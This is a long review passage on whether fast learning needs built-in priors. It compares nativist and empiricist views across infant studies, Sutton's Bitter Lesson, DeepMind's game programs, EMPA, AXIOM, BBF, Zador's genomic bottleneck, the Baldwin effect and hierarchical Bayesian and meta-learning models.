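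Rothschild says that the new associationism is not a full defence of empiricism. Networks depend on architectures that the old associationists never imagined, and a single learning rule can operate alongside inborn biases about number, agents or space. He thinks the new associationism does not weaken the evidence from infants for such biases.

The caveat about data weakens his argument more than he allows. Carruthers's complaint was partly about learning from a single example. A trained language model can pick up a new word from one use of it, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This shows that slow, associative learning can build a fast learner, but not that a child's experience would be enough to build one. Researchers have begun to test that with networks trained on video recorded from children's point of view. An older argument does fail. It holds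 that nativism must be true because no workable account of learning is possible, and Rothschild traces it to Plato and the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for general learning in AI is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which draws on the field's history. Sutton thinks the same pattern has repeated over 70 years. Researchers build their understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

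Sutton's explanation is mainly economic. The price of computation falls exponentially, but over a single project it looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems the only way to improve. He concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning. In his view, they should leave out simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because the world is endlessly complex. Space, objects and agents come close to Spelke's list of core knowledge.

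His own evidence doesn't support a rule quite that strict. He says that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are assumptions about symmetry. Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods built on computation have historically beaten methods built on human knowledge. The soft reading fits the history better, but it is a claim about engineering, where computation has become cheaper every year. The amount of experience in a child's first year has not increased in the same way.

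In a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton insisted that supervised learning does not happen in nature. Squirrels learn about the world without going to school, and infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy. He said in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that nobody can tell a child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Rothschild agrees that there are no labels in nature, but points out that whatever happens next can serve as the correct answer to a prediction. They disagree less than it sounds, since Sutton also counts prediction among the basic ways animals learn.

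None of this settles what animals know at birth. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which can't safely learn about falling by trial and error.

Sutton is less critical of prior knowledge in the interviews than in the essay. He told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with it and that nature and nurture "should be friends", but that in practice people attached to existing knowledge have neglected learning. He considers language models a good example of the bitter lesson because they use enormous computation, but also a bad one because they depend on what people have written. According to The Tech (2026), he has called large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for superintelligence.

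He also told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. Networks that do generalise, he said, do so because researchers tried designs until they found one that worked. Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple arithmetic to olympiad problems, and Sutton answered that nobody knows what was already in their training data. If Sutton is right, people still supply much of the bias in modern AI through their choice of design.

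### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's series of game-playing programs comes close to a direct test of this view, because each new program did without something people had given the previous one.

| Program | What the designers removed | What they kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | (Starting point) | Expert games, handmade features, rules, tree search, convolution | Beat the Go champions Fan Hui and Lee Sedol |
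| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Expert games and handmade features | Rules, board symmetries, tree search, convolution | Beat AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetries, most tuning for each game | Rules, board-shaped inputs, tree search, convolution | Beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40, and champion chess and shogi programs |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, tree search, convolution | Matched AlphaZero, and learned 57 Atari video games |

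AlphaGo Zero learned Go without expert games. According to Silver and colleagues' *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), its designers gave it only the rules. The program learns by playing itself. For each position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A tree search then explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that have turned out well so far. The search usually chooses a better move than the network's first guess, so its choices can replace expert games as the source of correct answers in training. The network learns to predict both these choices and the winner.

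AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning. Each position has eight such versions, so one position became eight training examples. Chess has no equivalent, because pawns move only forwards, and AlphaZero didn't use symmetry in any game, including Go. Symmetry had given AlphaGo Zero at most eight times as much data, and DeepMind could make up the difference by generating more.

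*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish. It also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, the champion program at shogi, or Japanese chess. Its 60–40 win over AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence that removing knowledge helps, because the designers had also changed the training procedure and the opponent was a version trained for only three days, although DeepMind had trained another for far longer.

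MuZero relied less on the rules of the game than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's search used them to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero replaced all three uses with learned predictions. One part of its network turns the board into a set of numbers, another predicts how those numbers will change after a move, and a third uses them to predict good moves and the likely winner. The numbers don't have to describe the pieces, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero still received a list of legal moves for the actual position, and the real rules still determined who had won. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

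### Marcus's reply

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus objected that people had built in a great deal. Its programmers supplied tree search, so the program never learned it. They also supplied the rules, the layout of the board, and convolution, which suits a board where the same local pattern can appear in many places. Silver and colleagues acknowledged much of this for AlphaZero and listed the knowledge of each game that was still built in.

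Marcus compared these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score. That system was closer to a blank slate because it had no rules or tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and failed, and inferred that AlphaGo owed some of its strength to its extra structure. He had no evidence of such an attempt, but later results partly support the inference. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero without search on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

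MuZero is evidence against Marcus on whether the rules need to be built in. He had thought DeepMind unlikely to do as well if it removed more knowledge, and he expected a system for both board games and Atari to need more built-in machinery than systems for either alone. MuZero handled both, with less built-in knowledge of the board games than AlphaZero had. However, it still required training a separate specialist network for each game.

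Marcus also cited the tree search as support for an old nativist idea, that to learn grammar, children need inborn machinery for handling trees. A tree of possible moves and a tree of the phrases in a sentence have a similar mathematical form, but a program's need for the first is little evidence that a child needs the second. Marcus himself thinks people probably learn to search through moves.

His main point stands, since even MuZero was not a blank slate. But tree search and convolution are architectural biases that contain no facts about how to play Go well, so Elman and Buckner could accept both. The expert games, the symmetries and most uses of the rules supplied content, and the programs did without them without becoming visibly weaker.

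### Unlimited practice

They could do so because they could easily get a great deal of practice. AlphaZero played 21 million games against itself to learn Go, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 5,700 years. The version of MuZero that used less data played 200 million frames of each Atari game, about 39 days of continuous play, and reached a median score of 731% of the human testers' level. The standard version used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play.

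A learner with a weaker bias needs more examples, as the sample bound implies, but that hardly matters when a computer can generate as many as it needs. The sequence from AlphaGo to MuZero is good evidence that a learner can do without inborn content in such a domain. It provides little evidence about learning from only a few examples, which it was not designed to test.

Games are also unusually easy to learn by trial and error. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, note that a game offers few possible actions and a state that is easy to track, whereas a realistic body can move in roughly 200 to 300 independent ways. They think a learner needs to observe the world as well as act on it, because observation can supply compact representations that make trial and error manageable. They also cite some of the looking-time experiments that Spelke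 relies on, but they think infants learn by watching to be surprised at impossible events. Looking times alone can't show whether these expectations are innate or learned. To make a convincing case that they are learned, empiricists need a general learner that acquires similar expectations from a few months of an infant's experience.

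## The view that machines need human-like starting knowledge

Some researchers argue that machines need expectations like those of infants to learn as quickly and flexibly as people, but leave open where infants' expectations come from. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known case for this view.

They call two of their ingredients "start-up software" because children have them early. The first, intuitive physics, is a set of expectations about objects much like Spelke's principles. The second, intuitive psychology, is the expectation that other beings have goals and beliefs. For instance, a child who watches an expert play a new video game can assume that the character on the screen is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, and so work out which objects are good or bad.

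The other main ingredients concern learning itself. People build causal models, which represent what makes things happen, not just which inputs go with which outputs. If the goal of a game changes to getting the lowest possible score, someone who understands the game can try for that without practising from the start again. Compositionality means building new ideas from parts one already has. If people represent a handwritten letter as a few pen strokes and the relations between them, that helps explain how they can recognise and draw a new letter after seeing it once. Lake and colleagues add learning-to-learn, in which earlier tasks supply the priors for later ones.

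They take no position on whether any of this is innate, and say some of it may come from experience. They claim that a learner needs these priors to learn as fast as people do. Evidence that infants learn about solidity in their first months would therefore not refute this claim.

### The Frostbite comparison

Their main example was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, the DeepMind network that Marcus considered closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo, reached human level on 29 of 49 Atari games. On Frostbite, however, after 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% of what a professional tester scored after about two hours of practice. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but one of them scored below 3.5% after its first two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

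Ullman and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play. Ullman scored 7,810 points after 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20. This was an informal trial by two people who already knew what they hoped to find, but both scored well above the tester's average of 4,335.

A reviewer objected that people and DQN were solving different problems, since people have years of relevant experience and DQN started from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. Their answer is fair, but the comparison is evidence only that prior knowledge saves people a great deal of practice. It doesn't show which parts of that knowledge matter. The figures are also ten years old, and networks now learn much faster.

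### Marcus's list

Marcus is more willing to say what designers should build in. He lists ten things, which he took partly from his own work on mental computation and partly from Spelke's work on infants.

Three items concern the format of thought: structured representations, operations over variables (such as "double x", which works for numbers one has never seen), and the distinction between a type and its instances, such as dogs in general and this dog. Five concern the world: objects, affordances (what an object visibly allows one to do), causality, closeness in space and time, and a capacity to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals. The other two are cost-benefit analysis and translational invariance, the ability to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. He later thought he should have included time, and perhaps other people's intentions.

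The list includes both content and architecture. An empiricist like Buckner could accept translational invariance, which convolution largely supplies, and still reject *object*. Marcus considered his case for innateness weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because he knew of no systematic search for the innate knowledge that helps across many kinds of problems.

### How EMPA learns a game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, turned the argument into a working program. Their group included Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, who had both worked on the earlier paper. They named the program EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. It describes each game in a simple language for Atari-like games, and each description has three parts:

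- Objects come in classes, and each class has its own way of moving. It may stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid something.
- Interactions happen when objects of two classes touch. EMPA considers fourteen effects, including destroying, collecting and teleporting.
- The game ends in a win or a loss when the number of objects in some class reaches zero.

These assumptions are close to Spelke's principles for objects and agents, including the contact principle.

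EMPA uses Bayes' rule to compare descriptions by how well they predict what happens in the game. Tsividis and colleagues gave every description the same prior probability, so EMPA's bias about the rules lies entirely in what the language can express. With ten classes of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. The sample bound depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only about 86. If examples arrived at random, about 900 would be enough for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence.

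EMPA can do better than random examples because a single collision is so informative. Suppose, as a simplification, that exactly one of the fourteen effects holds when the player touches a blue block, and that all are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that the right rule gives the observed result a probability of 99%, and each wrong rule 1%. The player touches the block and it vanishes. The probability that touching destroys blue blocks is then

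0.99 / (0.99 + 13 × 0.01) ≈ 0.88

A second collision raises it to about 0.999. This works only because EMPA assumes that all blue blocks behave the same way every time.

The program therefore explores by trying to make objects collide when it hasn't yet seen their classes touch. In a game based on Zelda, it plans paths to a key, a door and each kind of creature. After picking up the key, it tests the other objects again, since carrying a key might change what they do. If an event breaks a rule, EMPA adds the smallest condition that would explain the exception, such as that the door opens only for a player with a key.

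EMPA plans by running its most probable description of the game as a simulator and searching through possible futures. It gives credit for partial progress, such as collecting one of the remaining diamonds, and for getting closer to the next one. It skips simulated states that contain nothing new, which keeps the search manageable.

### EMPA against people and networks

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games and recruited 300 people to play them, with twenty playing each game. Every object was a plain coloured block, so players couldn't recognise a key or a monster by its appearance. They measured efficiency by multiplying the share of a game's levels that a player won by the number of levels won per action.

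EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on roughly two thirds of the games. Double DQN, an improved version of the network in the Frostbite comparison, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In the puzzle game Bait, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 actions. Double DQN took 250,000 actions to win two levels and hadn't won the other three after a million.

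The comparison favoured EMPA in several ways. It received a list of objects and their positions, while the network had to find them in the pixels. Its designers told it which object it controlled and which objects were walls. The games also paused while EMPA planned, but kept running while people thought. People generally finished within 1,000 actions, and the network was still choosing most of its moves at random long after that. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that such networks were not designed to learn this quickly and are not a serious model of how people do it.

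The researchers tested weakened versions of EMPA to see which parts mattered. With partly random exploration, it failed many games that require doing several things in the right order to win. Without the credit for partial progress, or without the rule for skipping familiar states, it failed others. These versions failed about as often as Double DQN, even though they still described games in terms of objects and rules. So describing games this way was not enough on its own for human-like learning.

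The experiment does not show how much the vocabulary contributed, because every version had it. To find out, researchers would have to use the same exploration and planning methods with a less suitable vocabulary. It would be hard to change only the vocabulary, because EMPA defines its exploration and planning goals in terms of objects.

### Finding objects in pixels

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a program that doesn't need a list of objects. Its designers built in three assumptions: a scene consists of objects, each object's path breaks up into stretches of simple motion (such as falling or bouncing), and objects affect one another only occasionally.

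One component groups pixels into objects by colour and position, and another sorts the objects into types. A third keeps a library of motions that all objects share. The fourth predicts an object's next motion, and any reward, from its type, its nearest neighbour and the player's action. Each component adds a category when an observation fits no existing one. Every 500 frames, the program tries to merge similar categories, which lets it generalise from single events. For example, after a few balls have hit the bottom of the screen in different places, it can predict a penalty anywhere along the bottom.

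The designers tested AXIOM on ten games they had created, against BBF and DreamerV3, two deep-learning programs known for learning from little data. After 10,000 actions, AXIOM's average total reward was higher than both rivals' on six games, level with the better rival's on two and lower than both on two. In Hunt, AXIOM scored 206, while its rivals scored 4 and 6. In Cross, it scored −68, while they scored −48 and −27. Without merging, AXIOM's score in Hunt fell to 48.

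In another version, the designers set by hand the distance at which objects interact, and the average reward rose on nine of the ten games. So more built-in knowledge helped, although the designers had to tune that distance separately for each game. Every version used objects. The designers also made the games themselves for this purpose, using single-coloured shapes, and left Atari for future work.

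### Who chose the vocabulary?

The most serious objection to EMPA is that its designers wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the true rules were almost always among those it could consider. EMPA could never learn, for example, that a switch opens a distant door, because its language lets an object's class change only when something touches the object.

People who build such systems make the same criticism. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues say that researchers end up designing the hypothesis space by hand for each new domain.

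One reply is that evolution may have done for people what the designers did for EMPA, by fitting their expectations to a world of solid objects and animals with goals. Marcus similarly describes evolution as a way of building machinery that contains prior knowledge, not as an alternative to having any. On this view, fast learning comes from a well-fitted prior, so giving one to a machine isn't cheating.

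The reply is a good defence of built-in priors in general, but a weaker one of EMPA's. Human priors did not evolve to fit particular games, yet people also learn games with distant switches, so their hypothesis space must be much larger than EMPA's or easier to extend. On the other hand, people design video games for other people, which may make human priors look more general than they are. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work as well in environments that fit its hypotheses less closely. A fairer test would use games designed by people who did not choose the program's vocabulary.

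Ahmed and colleagues built TheoryCoder, a program with a less restricted vocabulary for rules. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the rules of each game in Python, a programming language that can express almost any rule. TheoryCoder solved every level of two games on which EMPA had done badly, using one request to the language model for each game. OpenAI's o1, which had to plan its moves directly, won one of five levels in the first game and one of four in the second.

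TheoryCoder still relied on abstract actions that its designers wrote, such as "move to". Ahmed and colleagues argue that people also bring such abstractions to a new game. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes a successor that learns its own abstractions, although much of the prior now comes from a language model trained on human writing. This supports the case for giving a learner rich priors but weakens the case for writing them by hand.

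### How far networks have caught up

Deep networks have also become much faster learners without built-in knowledge of objects. The usual test, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, reached human-level efficiency on this test in 2021. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues also reached human-level efficiency with BBF, which doesn't learn a simulator of the game for planning.

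BBF has a larger network than DQN and reuses its experience more, making eight updates per action where DQN made one every four actions. It also learns to predict its own future representations of the game, a form of self-supervised learning. Because a network can overfit to its earliest experience, the designers partly reset its connections at intervals. BBF needed at most one-sixteenth as much play as DQN and similar programs to reach human level.

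"Human level" here means an average over the middle half of the scores, which leaves out the worst quarter. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, ran BBF with fewer updates to save computation and got 0.84 on this measure, where 1 is the human score. Five such networks together got 0.96 but beat the human score on only ten of the 26 games. In Private Eye, they scored 60 points against the human score of 69,571. DreamerV3's scores in *NASDAQ* (2026) were similarly uneven, with a mean of 1.25 times the human score but a median of 0.49.

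On Frostbite, the single BBF network averaged 2,419 points after two hours of play, about 56% of the tester's score. Lake and colleagues reported less than 3.5%, so this is a large improvement even allowing for differences in how the researchers tested the networks.

The gap is larger with less practice. After 10,000 actions, BBF scored close to zero or below it on several of AXIOM's games, though it improved with more practice. The EMPA comparison predates BBF, so its figures exaggerate the present gap. But if BBF's sixteenfold efficiency gain carried over to the games in that comparison, a network once 1,000 times less efficient than people would still be about 60 times less efficient.

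## The view that priors are learned by evolution and by earlier experience

The fourth view builds on the comparison between evolution and EMPA's designers. Its supporters agree that fast learning depends on strong priors, but they think the priors were themselves learned earlier and usually more slowly, some through evolution and others through the learner's own experience.

Calling evolution a kind of learning uses the word "learning" more broadly than usual. Evolved priors are still innate, because the individuals who have them did not learn them. Someone who thinks priors are learned by evolution and by earlier experience can therefore accept all six of Spelke's core systems or none of them.

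### Evolution as the outer loop

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a newborn spider is ready to hunt. The spider has had no time to learn, so an undiscovered learning algorithm could not explain its ability, though one might explain what a two-year-old child knows. Zador also cites deer mice. Different species dig burrows of different length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

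He describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution changes genomes over many generations, and the only feedback is how many offspring each animal has. In the inner loop, a single animal learns during its lifetime. A network that starts from random connections has to acquire in one training run what an animal gets from both loops. If so, comparing its training with a person's first minute of a game, or even a whole childhood, leaves out much of what produced the person's skill.

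Animals still need the inner loop because evolution is too slow to track things that change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might evolve a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Innate tendencies and learning often combine in this way. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in their brains immediately start to form a map of the surroundings. Rats are born with the tendency to make maps but have to learn what each map contains.

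### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in all, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

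which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador says the genome is at least a million times too small, slightly more than his own figures imply, but the conclusion is the same. The genome can't list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for making them. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

Compact rules can generate a great deal of detail, so the bottleneck supports the doubts of Elman and his colleagues about inborn representations in the cortex less than it seems to. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, can wire a grid of any size. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the compressed code inside an image-generating network. The code contains no picture of a horse, but the network can produce one from it. In their comparison, the growing embryo decompresses the genome. They are writing about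 the form of the body, not about knowledge, though that form includes the brain's wiring.

Knowledge of the most general facts about the world might not need much space either. The physics engine of a video game takes up far less than 750 megabytes. The capacity argument therefore rules out an inborn list of connections but not inborn content.

### A skill in a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of wiring rules can encode a skill. They used a network that recognises handwritten digits and has 636,010 adjustable numbers, most of them connection strengths. A set of smaller networks, with 1,973 adjustable numbers in total, represented the genome. These networks took binary labels for two neurons in the digit network and produced the strength of the connection between them.

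Training alternated between the digit network and the genome networks. The researchers trained the digit network on 10,000 images, trained the genome networks to approximate the resulting connections, and rebuilt the digit network from that approximation. After 500 rounds, a newly built digit network recognised 94% of new digits with no further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With a genome of only 613 numbers, the new network recognised 79%. The same method compressed a network for colour photographs 92-fold, and that network's accuracy was 76% before further training, compared with 89% after full training.

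This is good evidence that compact rules can carry content, since the rebuilt network could read digits before it had any training of its own. It is weaker evidence about biology. A 322-fold compression is far short of 600,000-fold. The procedure also wrote the results of learning back into the genome, which animals can't do, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. And the network's initial ability still came from experience in the outer loop, which used about 5 million image presentations.

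The inborn skill gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. On the photographs, the compressed network followed the same learning curve as one that began with random connections, but started higher on it. When the task changed from digits to clothing, the digit genome slowed learning slightly.

A genome from the photographs was more useful for a new task, reading house numbers, where it helped as much as copying every connection while using 92 times fewer values. When the researchers transferred only the first layer in compressed form, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, versus 4.8 when they copied it uncompressed. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Apparently the early layers held features common to many images, and the last ones were specific to the old categories.

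Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful because it forces evolution to keep only what is general. In one experiment that fits this idea, a simulated cheetah that learned to run without compression often moved by tumbling or sliding on its back. A cheetah whose network had been compressed roughly fivefold ran normally from its first attempt and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger.

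### How learned solutions can become inborn

Animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes, but learning may still influence which traits become inborn. James Mark Baldwin and others proposed this in 1896, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways of setting them is useful. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor organisms that are close to the right combination.

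Each connection has its own gene, which fixes it correctly, fixes it wrongly, or leaves a switch that the organism sets by guessing. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the numbers. There are 1,000 organisms, and at the start each gene has a 25% chance of being correct, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being a switch. Every organism can make up to 1,000 random guesses. If it finds the winning combination after g guesses, its fitness, which determines how likely it is to become a parent, is

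1 + 19 × (1,000 − g) / 1,000.

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, while one born with all 20 correct connections has a fitness of 20.

About three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, since 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003. Suppose one of them has ten correct genes and ten switches. Each guess has a 1-in-1,024 chance of being right, so the organism has a 62% chance of succeeding within its lifetime. If it does, it will probably have more offspring, which inherit some of its correct genes but nothing it learned. Offspring with fewer switches tend to succeed sooner. Learning thus lets selection favour organisms that have only some of the correct genes, and over the generations correct genes replace many of the switches.

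Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that wrong genes disappear after about 20 generations, leaving about 55% of the genes correct and 45% as switches. There is little pressure to replace the remaining switches, because an organism with five of them needs about 32 guesses on average, which gives it a fitness of about 19.4 out of a possible 20. Turney reports that when Harvey ran the simulation for 500 generations, the switches became rarer but never vanished.

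*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that evolution can solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning. Hinton and Nowlan had said that it never did, because mating would break up a winning combination before it could spread. An organism with all 20 correct genes has about a 1-in-19 chance of passing on the full set when it mates with a random partner, but it gets about 20 matings for each one that an ordinary organism gets. On average, it therefore leaves 20/19 descendants with the full set, just enough for the combination to spread. In simulations without learning, 14 of 100 populations reached the solution within 150 generations.

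The other 86 did not, so learning may still help a good deal. Santos and colleagues add that there was no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature. Hinton and Nowlan said that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have no gradual path to a solution. They also noted that an organism has to recognise success, so some inborn goal must come before the learning.

Turney concludes that, in general, a learner in a stable world should begin with a weak bias and gradually move to a strong one. Selection does little to make knowledge inborn if animals can acquire it quickly and easily. The simulation therefore doesn't establish that knowledge of solid objects is inborn, even though such objects have been part of every animal's world. A chick that has to feed itself soon after hatching has more need of inborn knowledge of objects than an infant whose parents carry it around for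 months.

### Learning what to expect from the next bag

Experience can also produce a strong prior within minutes. Goodman illustrated this with bags of marbles, and a simplified version shows the arithmetic. Suppose that in a stack of large bags, either each bag holds marbles of a single colour, equally likely to be black or white, or each bag holds an even mix of the two. A learner who starts out thinking these possibilities equally likely draws four marbles from each of three bags, and the four from each bag match in colour.

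If bags are all one colour, the chance of drawing four black marbles from a bag is 1/2, and the same goes for four white ones. If bags are mixed, the chance is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. Each bag therefore favours the first possibility by 8 to 1, and the three together favour it by 8³ = 512 to 1. The learner now draws one black marble from a fourth bag. This is equally likely either way, so the odds stay the same, and

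P(next marble is black) = (512/513) × 1 + (1/513) × 1/2 ≈ 0.999.

Without the earlier bags, the odds would still be even, and the answer would be 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. A single marble from the new bag is almost conclusive because of the twelve marbles already drawn from other bags.

Goodman called a belief such as "each bag is all one colour" an overhypothesis. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses the word for any abstract knowledge that sets up a space of more specific hypotheses. Its model allows bags to hold any mixture of colours, and learns both what is in each bag and how uniform bags tend to be. After 20 uniform bags and one black marble from a new bag, it predicts that 99% of the new bag is black. A version that can't learn about bags in general predicts only 75%.

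The model also predicts which experience is most useful. A learner who can draw 64 marbles learns more about bags in general by drawing two from each of 32 bags than by drawing 32 from each of two, since a couple of uniform bags might be exceptions. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags gives the learner no information about whether bags are uniform.

Children seem to learn some priors about words from earlier experience. By the age of two, they expect things with the same name to have the same shape. Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds four invented names, each for two objects that matched in shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks, the children heard a new name for a new object and had to choose which of three other objects had the same name. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% of the time in a repeat of the experiment.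 Children don't normally show this preference even at 19 months. The trained children also learned more object names outside the laboratory.

Other children saw the same objects without hearing names, and they did not extend the pattern to new categories. The model predicts that they would have if they had realised which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that perhaps the children did not realise this, but the preference may depend on language in a way the model leaves out.

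Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, tested nine-month-olds with a task close to the marble example. An experimenter took four objects of the same shape from each of three boxes, with a different shape for each box. She then took an object of a new shape from a fourth box, followed by a second object. Infants looked for an average of 14.3 seconds when the second object's shape differed from the first's and 11.3 seconds when it matched. When they saw the mismatched object come from one of the other boxes, they did not look longer. A second experiment gave the same result for colour. So infants can form a new expectation about boxes in general from a dozen objects.

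Carey's point about bags applies here too, since the infants could learn this only if they could already represent objects, boxes and shapes. Kemp and colleagues face a similar regress, because they supply the top level of their model themselves. They accept that some overhypotheses must be innate, and they propose adding levels until the top one is simple or general enough to be plausibly inborn. A child would then inherit much less than Spelke proposes, but nobody has yet built such a hierarchy down to what an infant sees and hears.

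### Networks that acquire a prior

Meta-learning gives neural networks priors in a similar way. Researchers train a network on many different tasks, so memorising any one of them is useless. The network does better by working out from the first few examples which kind of task it has been given. After training, its connections hold expectations about tasks in general, and it can learn a new task from the examples it is given without further changes to those connections.

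Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, show how far this can go. They trained a network only on artificial sequences, each from a new, randomly generated "language". Every language was a small system of a few dozen interacting parts that produced one byte at a time. To predict the next byte well, the network had to approximate a Bayesian calculation much like the one for the marbles:

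P(next byte | bytes so far) = Σ P(next byte | bytes so far, language) × P(language | bytes so far)

The sum includes every language the generator could produce. Languages that fit the earlier bytes well get more weight, just as uniform bags came to get more weight than mixed ones.

The researchers then gave the network Wikipedia text in six real languages. At first it could only guess among the 256 possible bytes, a prediction error of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of a language, the error had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, roughly equivalent to giving the correct byte a probability of between 54% and 19%. The network had acquired a prior broad enough for human languages without seeing any real text in training.

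Human choices influenced that prior. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose their generator's settings according to how well the network then predicted natural language, so their search acted as another outer loop. The network also trained on 150 billion bytes before it was given any real sentences. Meta-learning can give a general learner a strong prior, but, like evolution, it needs a great deal of experience.

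### Where the four views disagree

The factual disagreements among the four views come down to four questions.

The oldest question is whether infants know anything about objects, number and other people before they have experience of them. Spelke's view requires that they have at least some of this knowledge, while empiricists such as Buckner expect that they have none. Dewar and Xu found that nine-month-olds can form a general expectation within minutes. This makes the question harder to settle by testing infants of that age, because they have already had time to form many such expectations.

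Researchers also disagree about which priors adults use when they learn something new quickly. Lake and colleagues emphasise intuitive physics and psychology, but adults also know about ladders, keys and the conventions of video games. Experimenters can test how much people rely on one kind of knowledge by changing a game so that the knowledge no longer helps, but this doesn't show whether people were born with it.

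Empiricists also need to show that a general learner can acquire these priors from about as much experience as a child has. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from young children's point of view. It learned to pick out objects and track motion, although the researchers designed the procedures that extract those abilities from its predictions. They did not test whether it predicts that hidden objects persist. Learning an ability from child-sized data would show that innate content is unnecessary for that ability, though children might still have such content. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network could have lacked the right architecture, the chance to act on the world or a better learning rule, rather than innate content.

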